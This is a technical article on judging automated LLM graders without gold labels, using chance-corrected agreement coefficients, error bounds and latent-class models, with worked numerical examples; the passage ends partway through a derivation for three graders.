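# Judging automated graders without ground truth: what agreement statistics and latent-class models can show

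## The problem of grading without an answer key

An automated grader is a language model or classifier that assigns a label or score to another AI system's output. Developers, government institutes and academic researchers use graders where no answer key exists, for instance to decide whether a chatbot's reply to a question about explosives gave dangerous help or refused. Papers also call graders "judges" or "autograders", and they call grading with a large language model (LLM) "LLM-as-a-judge".

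Graders make mistakes, and the people who rely on them usually have trustworthy labels for little or none of the material. But they can collect almost any number of votes from the graders. A natural check is to have a panel of several graders label the same responses and see how often they agree. Statisticians and AI researchers disagree about how much anyone can learn about the graders' accuracy from their agreement.

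### What a grader does

Some tests don't need a grader of this kind. Anthropic's 2026 system card (the safety report published with a model) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes a hacking benchmark in which a program checks whether the model's attack on a browser component worked. Such a check is rarely possible for conversations. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) explain that string matching and the older word-overlap metrics often miss meaning and fail when the phrasing changes. A refusal that repeats the user's question may share more words with a harmful answer than with another refusal.

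Without an answer key, the evaluator writes a rubric. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, defines a rubric as a grading framework with explicit criteria for each scoring level, which evaluators develop with experts in the field. The evaluator sends prompts to the model under test and passes each response to the grader along with the rubric. The grader labels each response, and the evaluator reports the share that received a given label. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the move from human to automated grading with a fictional researcher who marks 100 answers by hand on a ten-point rubric and finds the work very slow. She gives the rubric and a few marked examples to a language model, and only afterwards asks whether she can trust it.

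Safety evaluations need many such labels. Anthropic tests single requests across 16 policy areas in seven languages, and it grades longer conversations against a separate rubric for each risk area. In its tests on influence operations, it counts partial help towards a harmful outcome as harmful, even if the model does not finish the task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "safe completion rate", the share of cases in which the model's response and actions stay within OpenAI's safety policies. In the same card, OpenAI warns against comparing its scores with those in earlier cards, because policies, graders and datasets change over time. A headline safety figure therefore depends on both the tested model and the grading setup.

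### Why gold labels are scarce

A gold label is one that evaluators treat as correct, usually after careful human review. Evaluators need an automated grader only when some responses lack gold labels.

Cost is the most obvious obstacle to human grading. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* says researchers turned to automation because human grading is slow and expensive and the volume of evaluations is growing. Dev and colleagues report that non-expert human graders took more than a thousand times as much time and money as their best automated method. Experts cost more, and in biology or cybersecurity only an expert may be able to tell a working protocol from a plausible-looking one that would fail. Responses in these fields also tend to be long, and the rubrics have many steps.

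There are then more responses to grade than experts have time to read. In Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1's alignment, tests generated tens of thousands of transcripts, while experts read hundreds. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that draw on retrieved documents, a language model scored 6,920 responses and human annotators checked 100 of them, about one in seventy.

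The last obstacle is that careful people disagree, and more money would not change that. Anthropic describes a case in which its model declined to give a user the injection dose they had asked for, then gave specific details on how to make an injection safer. Anthropic grades this test conservatively, and it flagged many responses of this type for their procedural detail even when they discouraged drug use. A clinician who works with drug users might well label the same text as harm reduction. An evaluator can adopt a rule to decide such cases, but the gold label then reflects that rule, and careful people may still disagree with it.

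### Reliability, validity and error rates

*Reliability* is how consistently a measurement gives the same result across graders or repetitions. A grader that flags every response containing the word "bomb" is highly reliable because it flags the same responses every time it is run. *Validity* is whether a measurement captures what its users want to measure. The same grader has poor validity as a measure of harm because it flags history essays that mention bombs and passes bomb-making instructions that use another word.

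A grader's error rates are defined by comparing its labels with the true ones. *Prevalence* is the true share of items in the class of interest. If 30 of 1,000 responses are harmful, the prevalence is 3%. *Sensitivity* is the share of truly harmful items that a grader flags, so a grader that flags 24 of those 30 has a sensitivity of 80%. The *false alarm rate* is the share of truly safe items that the grader flags. If it also flags 97 of the 970 safe responses, its false alarm rate is 10%.

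The grader in this example flags 121 responses, or 12.1%, about four times the true prevalence. The general relation is

flagged share = (sensitivity × prevalence) + (false alarm rate × (1 − prevalence)).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same relation for graders that mark answers correct or incorrect. It criticizes the common practice of reporting the share of answers the grader marks correct as if it were the true accuracy. In the paper's extreme case, a grader accepts every answer, so the reported accuracy is 100% however the tested model performs.

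*Conditional independence* is the assumption that, once an item's true label is fixed, one grader's vote carries no information about another's. If it holds, a grader with 80% sensitivity catches 80% of the harmful responses that a second grader caught and 80% of those that the second grader missed. The assumption fails when both graders tend to make errors on the same material, such as harmful instructions written in a slang that neither handles well.

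### Two worlds with identical votes

Suppose two graders label 1,000 responses and agree on every one, flagging the same 20 as harmful. At least two quite different situations would produce these labels.

| | World with 20 harmful responses | World with 100 harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| Both graders flag | 20 | 20 |
| Neither grader flags | 980 | 980 |
| Graders differ | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful responses that both miss | 0 | 80 |
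| Prevalence | 2% | 10% |
| Sensitivity of each grader | 100% | 20% |
| False alarm rate of each grader | 0% | 0% |

Two graders may flag the same 20 responses and no others. If those are the only harmful responses, both graders are perfect. But if 100 responses are harmful, both graders miss the same 80, and the tested model responds harmfully five times as often as the flagged share suggests. No statistic computed from the votes alone can distinguish these cases, because the votes are identical. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, equals 1 in both.

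In the relation above, the one observed number, the flagged share, depends on three unknown ones: the share of responses that are harmful, the graders' sensitivity and their false-positive rate. Many combinations can therefore produce the same result. Suppose both graders flag the same 20 of 1,000 responses, or 2%. With no false positives, there could be 20 harmful responses and a sensitivity of 100%, or 100 harmful responses and a sensitivity of 20%. There could also be 10 harmful responses that both graders catch and 10 safe ones that both wrongly flag. A second grader that always agrees with the first does not narrow these possibilities, and neither would testing a million responses if the proportions stayed the same.

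Conditional independence, an assumption about how the graders err, can close the gap. If it held and each of the two graders had a sensitivity of 20%, then among 100 harmful responses they would both flag about 4, both miss about 64, and differ on about 32. The graders in the example never differ, so anyone who accepts the assumption can rule out 100 harmful responses and will conclude that the graders are perfect (or, absurdly, wrong about every item). But nobody in the example can check the assumption, because it concerns what graders do on truly harmful responses and nobody knows which those are.

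Gold labels can also show whether the graders share a blind spot. Suppose an expert labels an audit sample, a subset of items drawn with known probabilities, made up of 100 random responses from the 980 that neither grader flagged. She should find about eight harmful ones if the graders share a blind spot of this size, and none if they are perfect.

The example also shows why the denominator matters. Eighty misses are 8% of all responses but 80% of the harmful ones, and the two graders are still right 92% of the time. Published figures sometimes use all responses as the denominator. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), a study of temporal and linguistic weaknesses in model safety, calculates its "false negative rate" by dividing the grader's misses by all 270 responses in the human-checked sample. This rate falls as harmful responses become rarer, even if the grader gets no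 better at catching them, so subtracting it from 100% does not give the grader's sensitivity.

### Three comparisons that reports often blur

Words such as "agreement" and "reliability" can refer to comparing a grader with itself, with other graders, or with humans, and each comparison measures something different.

An evaluator can measure a grader's consistency by running it again on the same items. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) define test–retest reliability as a grader's agreement with itself across independent repetitions, and they regard it as necessary for a good grader but not sufficient. They give the example of a grader that always picks the first of two responses, which would earn a perfect test–retest score despite having the largest possible position bias. A safety grader that labels everything safe would be equally consistent, with a sensitivity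 of zero.

Comparing graders with each other needs no gold labels either. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) takes this approach on six safety criteria, deliberately without a gold standard, to match how people use graders in practice. If two graders give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question that has one right answer, at least one of them is wrong, but if they agree, both may still be wrong, as they are 80 times in the example above. Dubois and colleagues ask whether disagreement reflects random noise or a consistent pattern, such as a grader that regularly scores two points higher than a human would. Averaging over more runs reduces the noise but does not change a consistent bias.

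Only the comparison with humans brings in information from outside the panel, and it bears on validity to the extent that the human labels are right. Lee and colleagues explicitly treat human judgement as the truth and assume that human disagreement is absent or has been resolved by a fixed protocol. When two or more people label the sample, their agreement with one another is a separate measure, which concerns the quality of the human labels. *RAG-Safety-Bench* reports the two kinds of agreement in separate rows, comparing each annotator with the grader and the annotators with each other. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* puts the kappa between its two human experts in the first row of a table whose title refers to validation and whose other rows concern the automated grader, so a hurried reader could easily mistake that kappa for the grader's agreement with the experts.

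The International Network advises evaluators to make sure that a grader's outputs have passed a check against human judgements on a representative sample. Separately, it says evaluators may also consider using several graders and computing their agreement.

### Four positions

People who work on this problem take four broad positions. The most common in practice is that agreement, once corrected for chance, is useful evidence of quality, because careless graders would seldom agree so often. A more ambitious position is that accuracy can be inferred from the pattern of votes using latent-class models. These models treat the true label as unobserved and estimate it together with each grader's error rates. Sceptics reply that only outside labels establish accuracy, because graders that make the same errors can produce the same votes as graders that are all correct. Others argue that there is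 often no single true label to recover, because competent people who fully understand a response may still disagree about whether it is harmful.

Much of the disagreement among the first three positions is about how often language models misjudge the same responses, and why. The more often they miss the same harmful responses, the more seriously an evaluator should take the world with 100 of them. If shared training data causes these errors, an evaluator could avoid the problem by choosing graders from different developers. It is also disputed whether a statistical model can estimate the dependence between graders from their votes alone or has to assume how dependent they are. The fourth position concerns the more basic question of whether "accuracy" has a definite meaning for the item being graded, which no number of votes or gold labels can settle.

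Evaluators have to choose graders in the meantime, and they have few settled practices to follow. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, in which the US standards institute NIST invites comments on a draft guide by 31 March 2026, describes consistent practices for making AI evaluations valid and reproducible as "only beginning to emerge".

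## Agreement corrected for chance as evidence of quality

Researchers relied on agreement between graders long before language models were used as graders. In 1955 William Scott proposed a way to check people who sort texts into categories, and in 1960 Jacob Cohen published the kappa coefficient. Joseph Fleiss extended the method to larger panels and used psychiatric diagnoses as an example. Klaus Krippendorff and Kilem Gwet later proposed alternatives. These methods work without an answer key, and the argument behind them applies to automated graders with little change.

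The argument for treating agreement as evidence of quality is that a label should depend on the item and not on who graded it. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (Moons and Vandervieren, 2025) describes the ideal as ratings that vary only when the thing being rated varies. If two graders apply the same rubric to the same response and give different labels, at least one of them is wrong, and the evaluator doesn't know which. On this view, labels that nobody can reproduce can't be valid, so agreement is a necessary test.

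*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, shows why the test is useful. Its developers had three graders (GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 3) score the same 200 outputs on each metric. They point out that when graders agree poorly, a benchmark's results depend on an arbitrary choice of grader. On one metric, noise sensitivity, Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement. The graders disagreed about the ranking of the outputs roughly as much as about the scores, so differences in strictness can't explain the result. A team using only one grader would not have noticed the problem.

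Other panels comfortably exceed their agreement thresholds. In *RECOM* (2026), a study of metrics for answers to Reddit questions, three graders scored 10,000 items and reached agreement of 0.90 for relevancy and 0.85 for faithfulness, above the study's threshold of 0.80. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) instead bases its threshold on human scores, counting a grader as human-like if its average kappa is within one standard deviation of the human mean of 0.801. The graders that passed had average kappas between 0.781 and 0.816.

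### What each coefficient means by chance

Two graders that label nearly everything safe will agree on most responses even if they read none of them. Scott, Cohen, Fleiss and Gwet all handle this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce and rescaling what is left:

coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A chance-corrected agreement coefficient is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for anything worse. Different coefficients use different definitions of chance agreement.

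*Scott's pi* calculates chance agreement as if both graders drew their labels at random from the pool of all their labels. If a share *q* of the pooled labels are flags, chance agreement is *q*² + (1 − *q*)². *Cohen's kappa* uses each grader's own flag rate. If one flags a share *a* of items and the other a share *b*, chance agreement is *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). *Fleiss' kappa* extends Scott's pi to more than two graders. Its observed agreement is the share of grader pairs that agree on an item, averaged over all items.

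*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement).

For yes-or-no labels, the expected disagreement is the probability that two labels drawn from the pool without replacement differ. Alpha also works with missing labels and with ordered scores, where it can count a small difference as less disagreement than a large one. For yes-or-no labels, alpha nearly equals Fleiss' kappa. *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) advises reporting only one of the two, since the other adds no more than a small-sample correction.

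*Gwet's AC1* instead assumes that graders usually have grounds for their labels and guess only when an item is hard to classify, so only guesses can produce agreement by chance. It estimates how common guessing is from how evenly the labels split, using 4*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the graders' average flag rate. This estimate equals 1 when graders flag half of the items and 0 when they flag none. Two guesses between two labels match half the time, so chance agreement is 2*q*(1 − *q*), which never exceeds one half. In *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) point out that when both graders have the same flag rate, AC1 uses the expected rate of disagreement where kappa uses the expected rate of agreement.

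### A worked example with rare harm

Suppose two graders label 1,000 responses, few of which are harmful.

| | Grader B flags | Grader B passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A flags | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| Grader A passes | 15 | 950 | 965 |
| Total | 35 | 965 | 1,000 |

The graders agree on 970 responses, or 97%. Each flags 3.5% of responses, so if they flagged independently and at random at that rate, they would agree 93.2% of the time (0.035² + 0.965²). Under AC1, chance agreement is instead 2 × 0.035 × 0.965, or 6.8%.

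| Coefficient | Chance agreement | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Scott's pi | 93.2% | 0.56 |
| Cohen's kappa | 93.2% | 0.56 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 93.2% | 0.56 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 6.8% | 0.97 |

Kappa compares the 30 disagreements in the table with the roughly 68 that random flagging would produce, while AC1 compares them with about 932. On the scale that Landis and Koch proposed for kappa in 1977, the kappa of 0.56 is "moderate" and the AC1 of 0.97 would be "almost perfect", although Geijer and colleagues warn that the scale doesn't apply to AC1.

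If the graders had flagged half of the responses and still disagreed on 30, kappa and AC1 would both be 0.94. Kappa falls from 0.94 to 0.56 only because flags are rare. Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti drew attention to this effect in 1990, and statisticians call it the kappa paradox or the prevalence paradox.

### Defect or fair warning

Critics of kappa regard its fall when one outcome dominates as a defect, because it can happen even if the graders have not changed. Suppose two graders each have a sensitivity of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1%, and make their errors independently given the true label. If half of the responses are harmful, the kappa between them is about 0.80. If 2% are harmful, it is about 0.57. A reader comparing the two figures might conclude that the second evaluation used worse graders. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017)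 found that the paradox appeared in their calculations once one outcome accounted for more than 60% of cases, and they suggest that researchers might always use AC1.

The best-known clinical comparison, *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013), also favours AC1. Pairs of raters, mostly psychiatrists, interviewed patients in Thailand and recorded which of 12 personality-disorder diagnoses applied. Across the four pairs in the analysis, raters agreed 96.6% of the time on average, with a mean kappa of 0.82 and a mean AC1 of 0.95. The gaps were widest for diagnoses that hardly anyone received. For avoidant personality disorder, one pair agreed on seven of eight patients, which gave a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of 0.86. Wongpakaran and colleagues, who include Gwet, conclude that AC1 is superior.

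The raw counts make that conclusion less secure. The pair with a kappa of 0 agreed that seven patients did not have the disorder, and only one rater diagnosed the eighth, so the data contain no evidence that they would recognise the same cases. In ten of the 48 comparisons, neither rater diagnosed anybody. Kappa is then zero divided by zero, but the study's tables list it as 1.000. Without those ten, the mean kappa would be about 0.77. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend marking such coefficients as not applicable and printing the counts.

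The example that Zec and colleagues use against kappa can also be used to support it. Three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials by whether they had randomised individuals or whole communities. All three gave the same answer for 84% of the trials, but kappa was 0.04 and AC1 was 0.88. One evaluator never chose "community", another chose it four times and the third six times. Together with the 84%, these counts imply that at least one evaluator chose "community" for nine trials, and that two evaluators agreed on that choice for only one of the nine. The low kappa would therefore have been more useful to anyone who wanted to find the community trials.

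AC1 can also be high for graders that don't read the responses. Suppose two such graders each flag 3.5% of responses at random. On average they would agree 93% of the time and both flag about one response in 1,000. Their kappa would be 0 and their AC1 about 0.93. Gwet's formula relies on the assumption that lopsided labels mean few items were hard enough to make graders guess, but these graders guessed on every item.

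*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* interprets low coefficients in two ways. It warns that rare labels can deflate alpha and kappa even when graders usually match, but it also attributes high raw agreement with low alpha to prevalence rather than reliability. The clearest case is judging whether a model refused to answer questions in areas such as financial advice, where refusals almost never occurred. Two graders, Command-A and Gemma, each labelled the same 300 queries in six languages, producing 1,800 labels per grader. Each agreed with itself across languages 99.89% of the time, with an alpha of 0.00. A single stray label among a grader's 1,800 would produce exactly those figures. On violent content, where refusals were common, Command-A's raw agreement was lower, at 96%, but its alpha was 0.91.

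An alpha of zero that depends on one label in 1,800 is weak evidence that a grader is unreliable. It mostly indicates that the sample had almost no refusals on which to test the grader. The 0.56 in the worked example is stronger evidence because it is based on 50 responses that at least one grader flagged. For the earlier pair of graders with 90% sensitivity, kappa falls as harmful responses become rarer, and flags also become less reliable. About 1% of each grader's flags are false alarms when half of the responses are harmful, compared with about 35% when 2% are harmful. For an evaluator who mainly wants to find rare harmful responses, kappa is usually the more informative coefficient, provided that the counts are reported with it.

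### How kappa relates to accuracy and F1

The four counts in a two-by-two table determine all of these measures. Let *a* be the number of responses that both graders flag, *b* and *c* the numbers that only one of them flags, and *d* the number that neither flags. Then

kappa = 2(*ad* − *bc*) / [(*a* + *b*)(*b* + *d*) + (*a* + *c*)(*c* + *d*)].

If the second set of labels comes from experts, raw agreement is the grader's accuracy, and kappa is that accuracy corrected for chance. When half of the items belong to each class, chance agreement is one half and kappa equals twice the accuracy minus one. A grader that is right 90% of the time on a balanced set therefore has a kappa of 0.80.

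F1 is a common measure of how well a grader finds one class. It combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flags that are correct, and equals 2*a* / (2*a* + *b* + *c*). It ignores *d*, the responses nobody flagged. As *d* grows and the other counts stay fixed, kappa approaches F1. In the worked example, F1 is 40/70, or 0.57, and kappa is 0.56. When harm is rare, kappa between two graders is therefore close to the share of one grader's flags that the other also raised, here 20 out of 35.

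Rao and Callison-Burch surveyed 24 papers on automated grading and compared the statistics they report. On binary labels, the Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations, the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation coefficient are all equal. A paper that reports several of them therefore provides only one piece of evidence, though it may seem to provide more. Kappa adds some information because it differs from phi when the two sets of labels have different flag rates.

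Scott's pi, kappa and phi all equal 0.556 in the worked example, but they differ if grader A flags only the 20 shared responses and grader B flags those and 30 more. Raw agreement stays at 97% and pi at 0.556, while kappa rises slightly to 0.559 and phi rises to 0.62. Kappa's rise is an instance of the second paradox that Feinstein and Cicchetti described, in which kappa goes up when the graders' flag rates diverge and raw agreement stays the same.

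Swapping the two disagreement counts, *b* and *c*, also leaves accuracy, F1, phi and kappa unchanged, so none of them can be used to distinguish a grader that misses harmful responses from one that raises false alarms. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore advise reporting all four counts, or at least precision and sensitivity.

### Kappa against benchmark labels

In March and April 2026, Norman and colleagues ran 21 graders from nine providers and applied these measures to the roughly 541,000 judgments they collected. Their kappas measure how well each grader agrees with a benchmark's labels, not how well the graders agree with one another.

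The graders were tested on three benchmarks. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons in which human experts chose the better of two answers or called a tie. JudgeBench has 350 items with objectively correct answers, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. On MT-Bench, the graders matched the human label 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every grader on MT-Bench, and by an average of about 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench.

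Chance agreement can't account for most of the gap between raw agreement and kappa on MT-Bench, although Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to it. They put chance agreement at about one third, which with raw agreement of 85% would give a kappa of about 0.78, but they report 0.48. Chance agreement would have to be about 71% to produce that value. More likely, the two figures cover different items, because the raw figure leaves out comparisons that the humans called ties, while kappa appears to include them.

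The gap between accuracy and kappa is easier to interpret on RewardBench. Kappa there is close to twice the accuracy minus one, as the formula predicts for two balanced classes. The best grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 95.6% of the time, which would give a kappa of 0.91, and its reported kappa is 0.90. On a balanced binary benchmark, the gap is therefore roughly the grader's error rate.

Their results on repeatability need no such adjustment. Qwen 3 8B repeated its own MT-Bench verdicts the most consistently of the 21 graders tested, scoring 0.992 out of 1, but it also had the largest position bias. It favored the answer in one of the two positions about 69% of the time. The researchers showed every pair in both orders, so an unbiased grader would have chosen each position equally often. On JudgeBench, swapping the order changed Qwen's verdict on 37% of items, and its kappa with the correct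 labels was 0.29. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a repeatability of 0.988 and a smaller but still marked position bias. Claude Opus 4.6 repeated itself slightly less often, at 0.958, and had almost no position bias.

### When a reliability coefficient measures the test material

Other reliability coefficients have entered AI evaluation from educational testing, and some need only one grader and no gold labels. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) examines one of these, the Kuder-Richardson coefficient KR-20. It measures internal consistency, which is how far the items of a test rank candidates in the same order. Evaluators could easily read it as a grader's reliability, but it doesn't measure agreement between graders.

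Zhu wrote checklists of ten elements for 15 science questions and built 210 short answers by inserting some elements and leaving out others, so the correct verdict on every element was known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged which elements each answer contained, and 180 answers received usable verdicts. KR-20 was 0.5223 on the grader's verdicts and 0.5231 on the correct ones, but the grader was wrong on 4.7% of the elements. Nearly all of its errors were accepting elements that were absent. It accepted 10.4% of absent elements and rejected 0.1% of present ones.

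The near-equality is partly a coincidence. If the grader had made the same number of errors independently, KR-20 would have averaged 0.47, but its errors clustered within answers and questions, which raised the coefficient. The 180 answers also came from only 13 questions, so the effective sample was too small to rule out a difference of 0.05 between the two values. A simulation supports the general point more firmly. Zhu held the error rate at 4.7% and moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 just by changing how widely the answers varied in quality. Even a very accurate grader has trouble ranking answers of similar quality consistently.

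Zhu recommends also computing any reliability coefficient on gold labels, to show what an error-free grader would score on the same material. Kappa between two graders does better on this check than KR-20, because two error-free graders would score 1 on any set that contains both classes. But when graders make errors, kappa also depends on the material, as in the earlier example, where it fell from 0.80 to 0.57.

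### What agreement proves about error

For binary labels, simple counting shows exactly what agreement establishes. Call the two graders' error rates *e*₁ and *e*₂, and let *s* be the share of items that both get wrong. If two graders give different answers to a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is wrong. The disagreement rate is therefore the share of items that only the first gets wrong, *e*₁ − *s*, plus the share that only the second gets wrong, *e*₂ − *s*. Rearranging gives

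(*e*₁ + *e*₂) / 2 = (disagreement rate / 2) + *s*.

The graders' mean error is half their disagreement rate plus the share of items they both get wrong. Corrada-Emmanuel (2023) gives an equivalent formula in *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* and credits it to Emmanouil Platanios and colleagues.

Since *s* can't be negative, two graders' mean error is at least half their disagreement rate. The graders in the worked example disagree on 3% of responses, so their mean error is at least 1.5%. This bound quantifies the claim that irreproducible labels can't be valid. If a grader contradicts itself on 20% of items between two runs, its average error over the two runs is at least 10%. The bound also holds with more than two labels, although the exact equation doesn't, because two graders can then disagree and both be wrong.

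Agreement puts no useful upper limit on the graders' mean error, because *s* can't be determined from the votes. In the worked example, *s* could in principle be anything from 0 to 97%. If the graders have a blind spot as large as the one in the earlier example, so that 80 of the 950 responses neither flagged are harmful, and they share no other errors, their mean error is 9.5% instead of 1.5%. Repeated runs of a biased grader are an extreme case, because nearly all of its errors recur and count towards *s*.

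Two graders' error rates can't differ by more than the rate at which the graders disagree. If gold labels show that one grader errs on 4% of a set of responses, and a cheaper grader disagrees with it on 3% of the same set, the cheaper one errs on at most 7%. That limit depends on having already checked the first grader against gold labels. It also applies to overall error, not sensitivity, so if harmful responses are rare, the cheaper grader could still miss most of them.

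Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, builds a warning system on the same asymmetry. Disagreement rules out some combinations of accuracy, such as both graders being perfect, while complete agreement rules out none. The user sets a minimum accuracy, for example 50% on every label. A program then checks, for every possible composition of the answer key, whether all the graders could have met that minimum. If no composition allows it, at least one grader has fallen short, and the system raises an alarm.

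The demonstration uses 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, with three possible labels: the first answer is better, the second is better, or they tie. One grader was GPT-4 and the other was a vote among the people who created MT-Bench. GPT-4 called three ties and the human panel called ten. If the answer key contained eight ties, GPT-4 must have missed more than half of them. If it contained very few, most of the panel's ties would be mistakes, which would lower its accuracy on the other labels. The program checked all 351 possible combinations of label counts in the answer key and found none in which both graders exceeded 46% accuracy on every label.

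The alarm has no false positives as long as the questions have correct answers, but it can't identify which grader is at fault, as Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) explains in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*. It can also understate the problem. Measured against the votes of other human experts, GPT-4's accuracy on ties was about 14%, far below the 46% that the alarm could detect. The method also couldn't set an alarm for any single label in this example, because any accuracy from 0% to 100% on that label was compatible with some possible answer key. A safety evaluator would most want a single-label alarm for the "harmful" label.

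Corrada-Emmanuel also suggests applying this reasoning to human labels. The experts behind MT-Bench agreed about 80% of the time. If each comparison has one correct answer, two experts who disagree on 20% of them have a mean error rate of at least 10%. He argues that researchers who build an answer key from disagreeing experts should report the highest accuracy that the disagreement allows.

None of these checks determines *s*, so an evaluator who wants an upper bound on the graders' error must either assume something about how the graders err or obtain gold labels.

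## Inferring accuracy from the pattern of votes

An evaluator without gold labels can still estimate how often graders are wrong by making an assumption about how they err. Latent-class models usually assume conditional independence, meaning that graders' errors are independent of one another given the true label. Under that assumption, the evaluator can use the votes of three graders to estimate the prevalence of harm and each grader's sensitivity and false alarm rate.

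Medical statisticians developed these models because many conditions have no definitive test. *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) cites a finding that about a third of medical articles evaluating a diagnostic test used no well-defined gold standard. Crowdsourcing raises the same problem, with paid workers in place of tests. The data-labelling company Toloka includes the best-known algorithm in its software.

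### Why correlation can measure accuracy

If conditional independence holds for two graders, their flags can be correlated over the whole set only because both depend on whether a response is harmful. Both graders flag harmful responses more often than safe ones, and the better they separate the two classes, the stronger the correlation is.

The covariance of two graders is the share of responses that both flag, minus the product of their flag rates, which is the share that both would flag if their votes were unrelated. Let *J* be a grader's sensitivity minus its false alarm rate, a quantity that medical statisticians know as Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags at random. Under conditional independence,

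covariance = prevalence × (1 − prevalence) × *J*₁ × *J*₂.

Kappa's numerator is twice the covariance between two graders' votes, so kappa depends on both the graders' error rates and the prevalence of harm. This is why it falls when harmful responses become rarer. A latent-class model estimates the error rates and the prevalence separately. Walter and Irwig consider this a good reason to prefer error rates to agreement coefficients wherever the data allow.

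### Counting unknowns

*R* graders voting yes or no can produce 2^*R* patterns of votes. The patterns' shares must add up to 1, so the evaluator observes 2^*R* − 1 free frequencies. The unknowns are the prevalence and each grader's two error rates, 2*R* + 1 in all. A second population adds another 2^*R* − 1 free frequencies. If the graders have the same error rates in both populations, it adds only one unknown, its own prevalence.

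| Graders | Populations | Free frequencies | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 1 | 15 | 9 |

Two graders on one population are not enough to infer their accuracy, even with conditional independence. Suppose each flags 24% of responses and both flag 13.6%. If they beat chance, the prevalence could be anywhere from about 12% to 42%. The table below lists three of the possibilities, assuming for simplicity that the graders are equally good. If a third grader of the same quality were added, all three would flag the share of responses given in the last column.

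| Prevalence | Sensitivity | False alarm rate | Two graders both flag | Three graders all flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 99.8% | 13.7% | 13.6% | 12.2% |
| 20% | 80.0% | 10.0% | 13.6% | 10.3% |
| 40% | 58.3% | 1.1% | 13.6% | 7.9% |

All three rows fit the votes of two graders equally well. Adding another grader shows which row is correct, because the share of items flagged by all three graders differs from row to row.

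Even with as many frequencies as unknowns, the evaluator can find a solution only if both classes occur in the data and each of the three graders does better or worse than chance. If one grader flags at random, its covariance with each of the other two is zero, which leaves the evaluator with only two informative graders.

Even when these conditions hold, two solutions fit the votes equally well, and they differ only in which class is called "harmful". For example, if 20% of the items are harmful and the graders have 80% sensitivity and a 10% false alarm rate, the pattern of votes is the same as if 80% were harmful and the graders had 10% sensitivity and an 80% false alarm rate. Steinhardt and Liang (2016), in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, describe a classifier that has learned to recognise the digits 0 and 1. If the meanings of the two digits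 were reversed after training, nobody could detect the change from unlabelled images.

An evaluator can exclude the swapped solution by assuming that the graders beat chance, meaning that their sensitivity exceeds their false alarm rate. This is a mild assumption for any grader worth using. Conditional independence is a much stronger assumption, and the evaluator can't test it with three graders, because seven unknowns can usually reproduce seven frequencies exactly. With four graders there are six more frequencies than unknowns, and Walter and Irwig suggest using these to check the fit.

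### Solving for three graders

For three graders, anyone can compute a solution by hand. Pepe and Janes (2005) derived it in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis* because they thought users trusted software too much when they couldn't trace its results back to the data.

For example, three graders might each flag 24% of responses, with each pair jointly flagging 13.6% and all three flagging 10.32%. The covariance of each pair is then 0.136 − 0.24², or 0.0784.

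The next quantity measures how far the three graders vote together beyond what the pairs explain. Write *p*₁ for the first grader's flag rate, *p*₁₂ for the share that the first two both flag, and so on. The three-way term is

*t* = *p*₁₂₃ − *p*₁₂*p*₃ − *p*₁₃*p*₂ − *p*₂₃*p*₁ + 2*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃.

Here *t* = 0.1032 − 3(0.136 × 0.24) + 2(0.24³) = 0.032928. Dividing it by the square root of the product of the three covariances gives a standardised value,

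*V* = 0.032928 / √(0.0784³) = 1.5.

The prevalence follows from *V* alone:

prevalence = 1/2 − √(1/4 − 1/(4 + *V*²)) = 0.5 − √(0.25 − 0.16) = 0.5 − 0.3 = 20%.

The formula has a second root, 80%, which belongs to the swapped solution. If *V* is negative, most responses are harmful and the larger root is correct.

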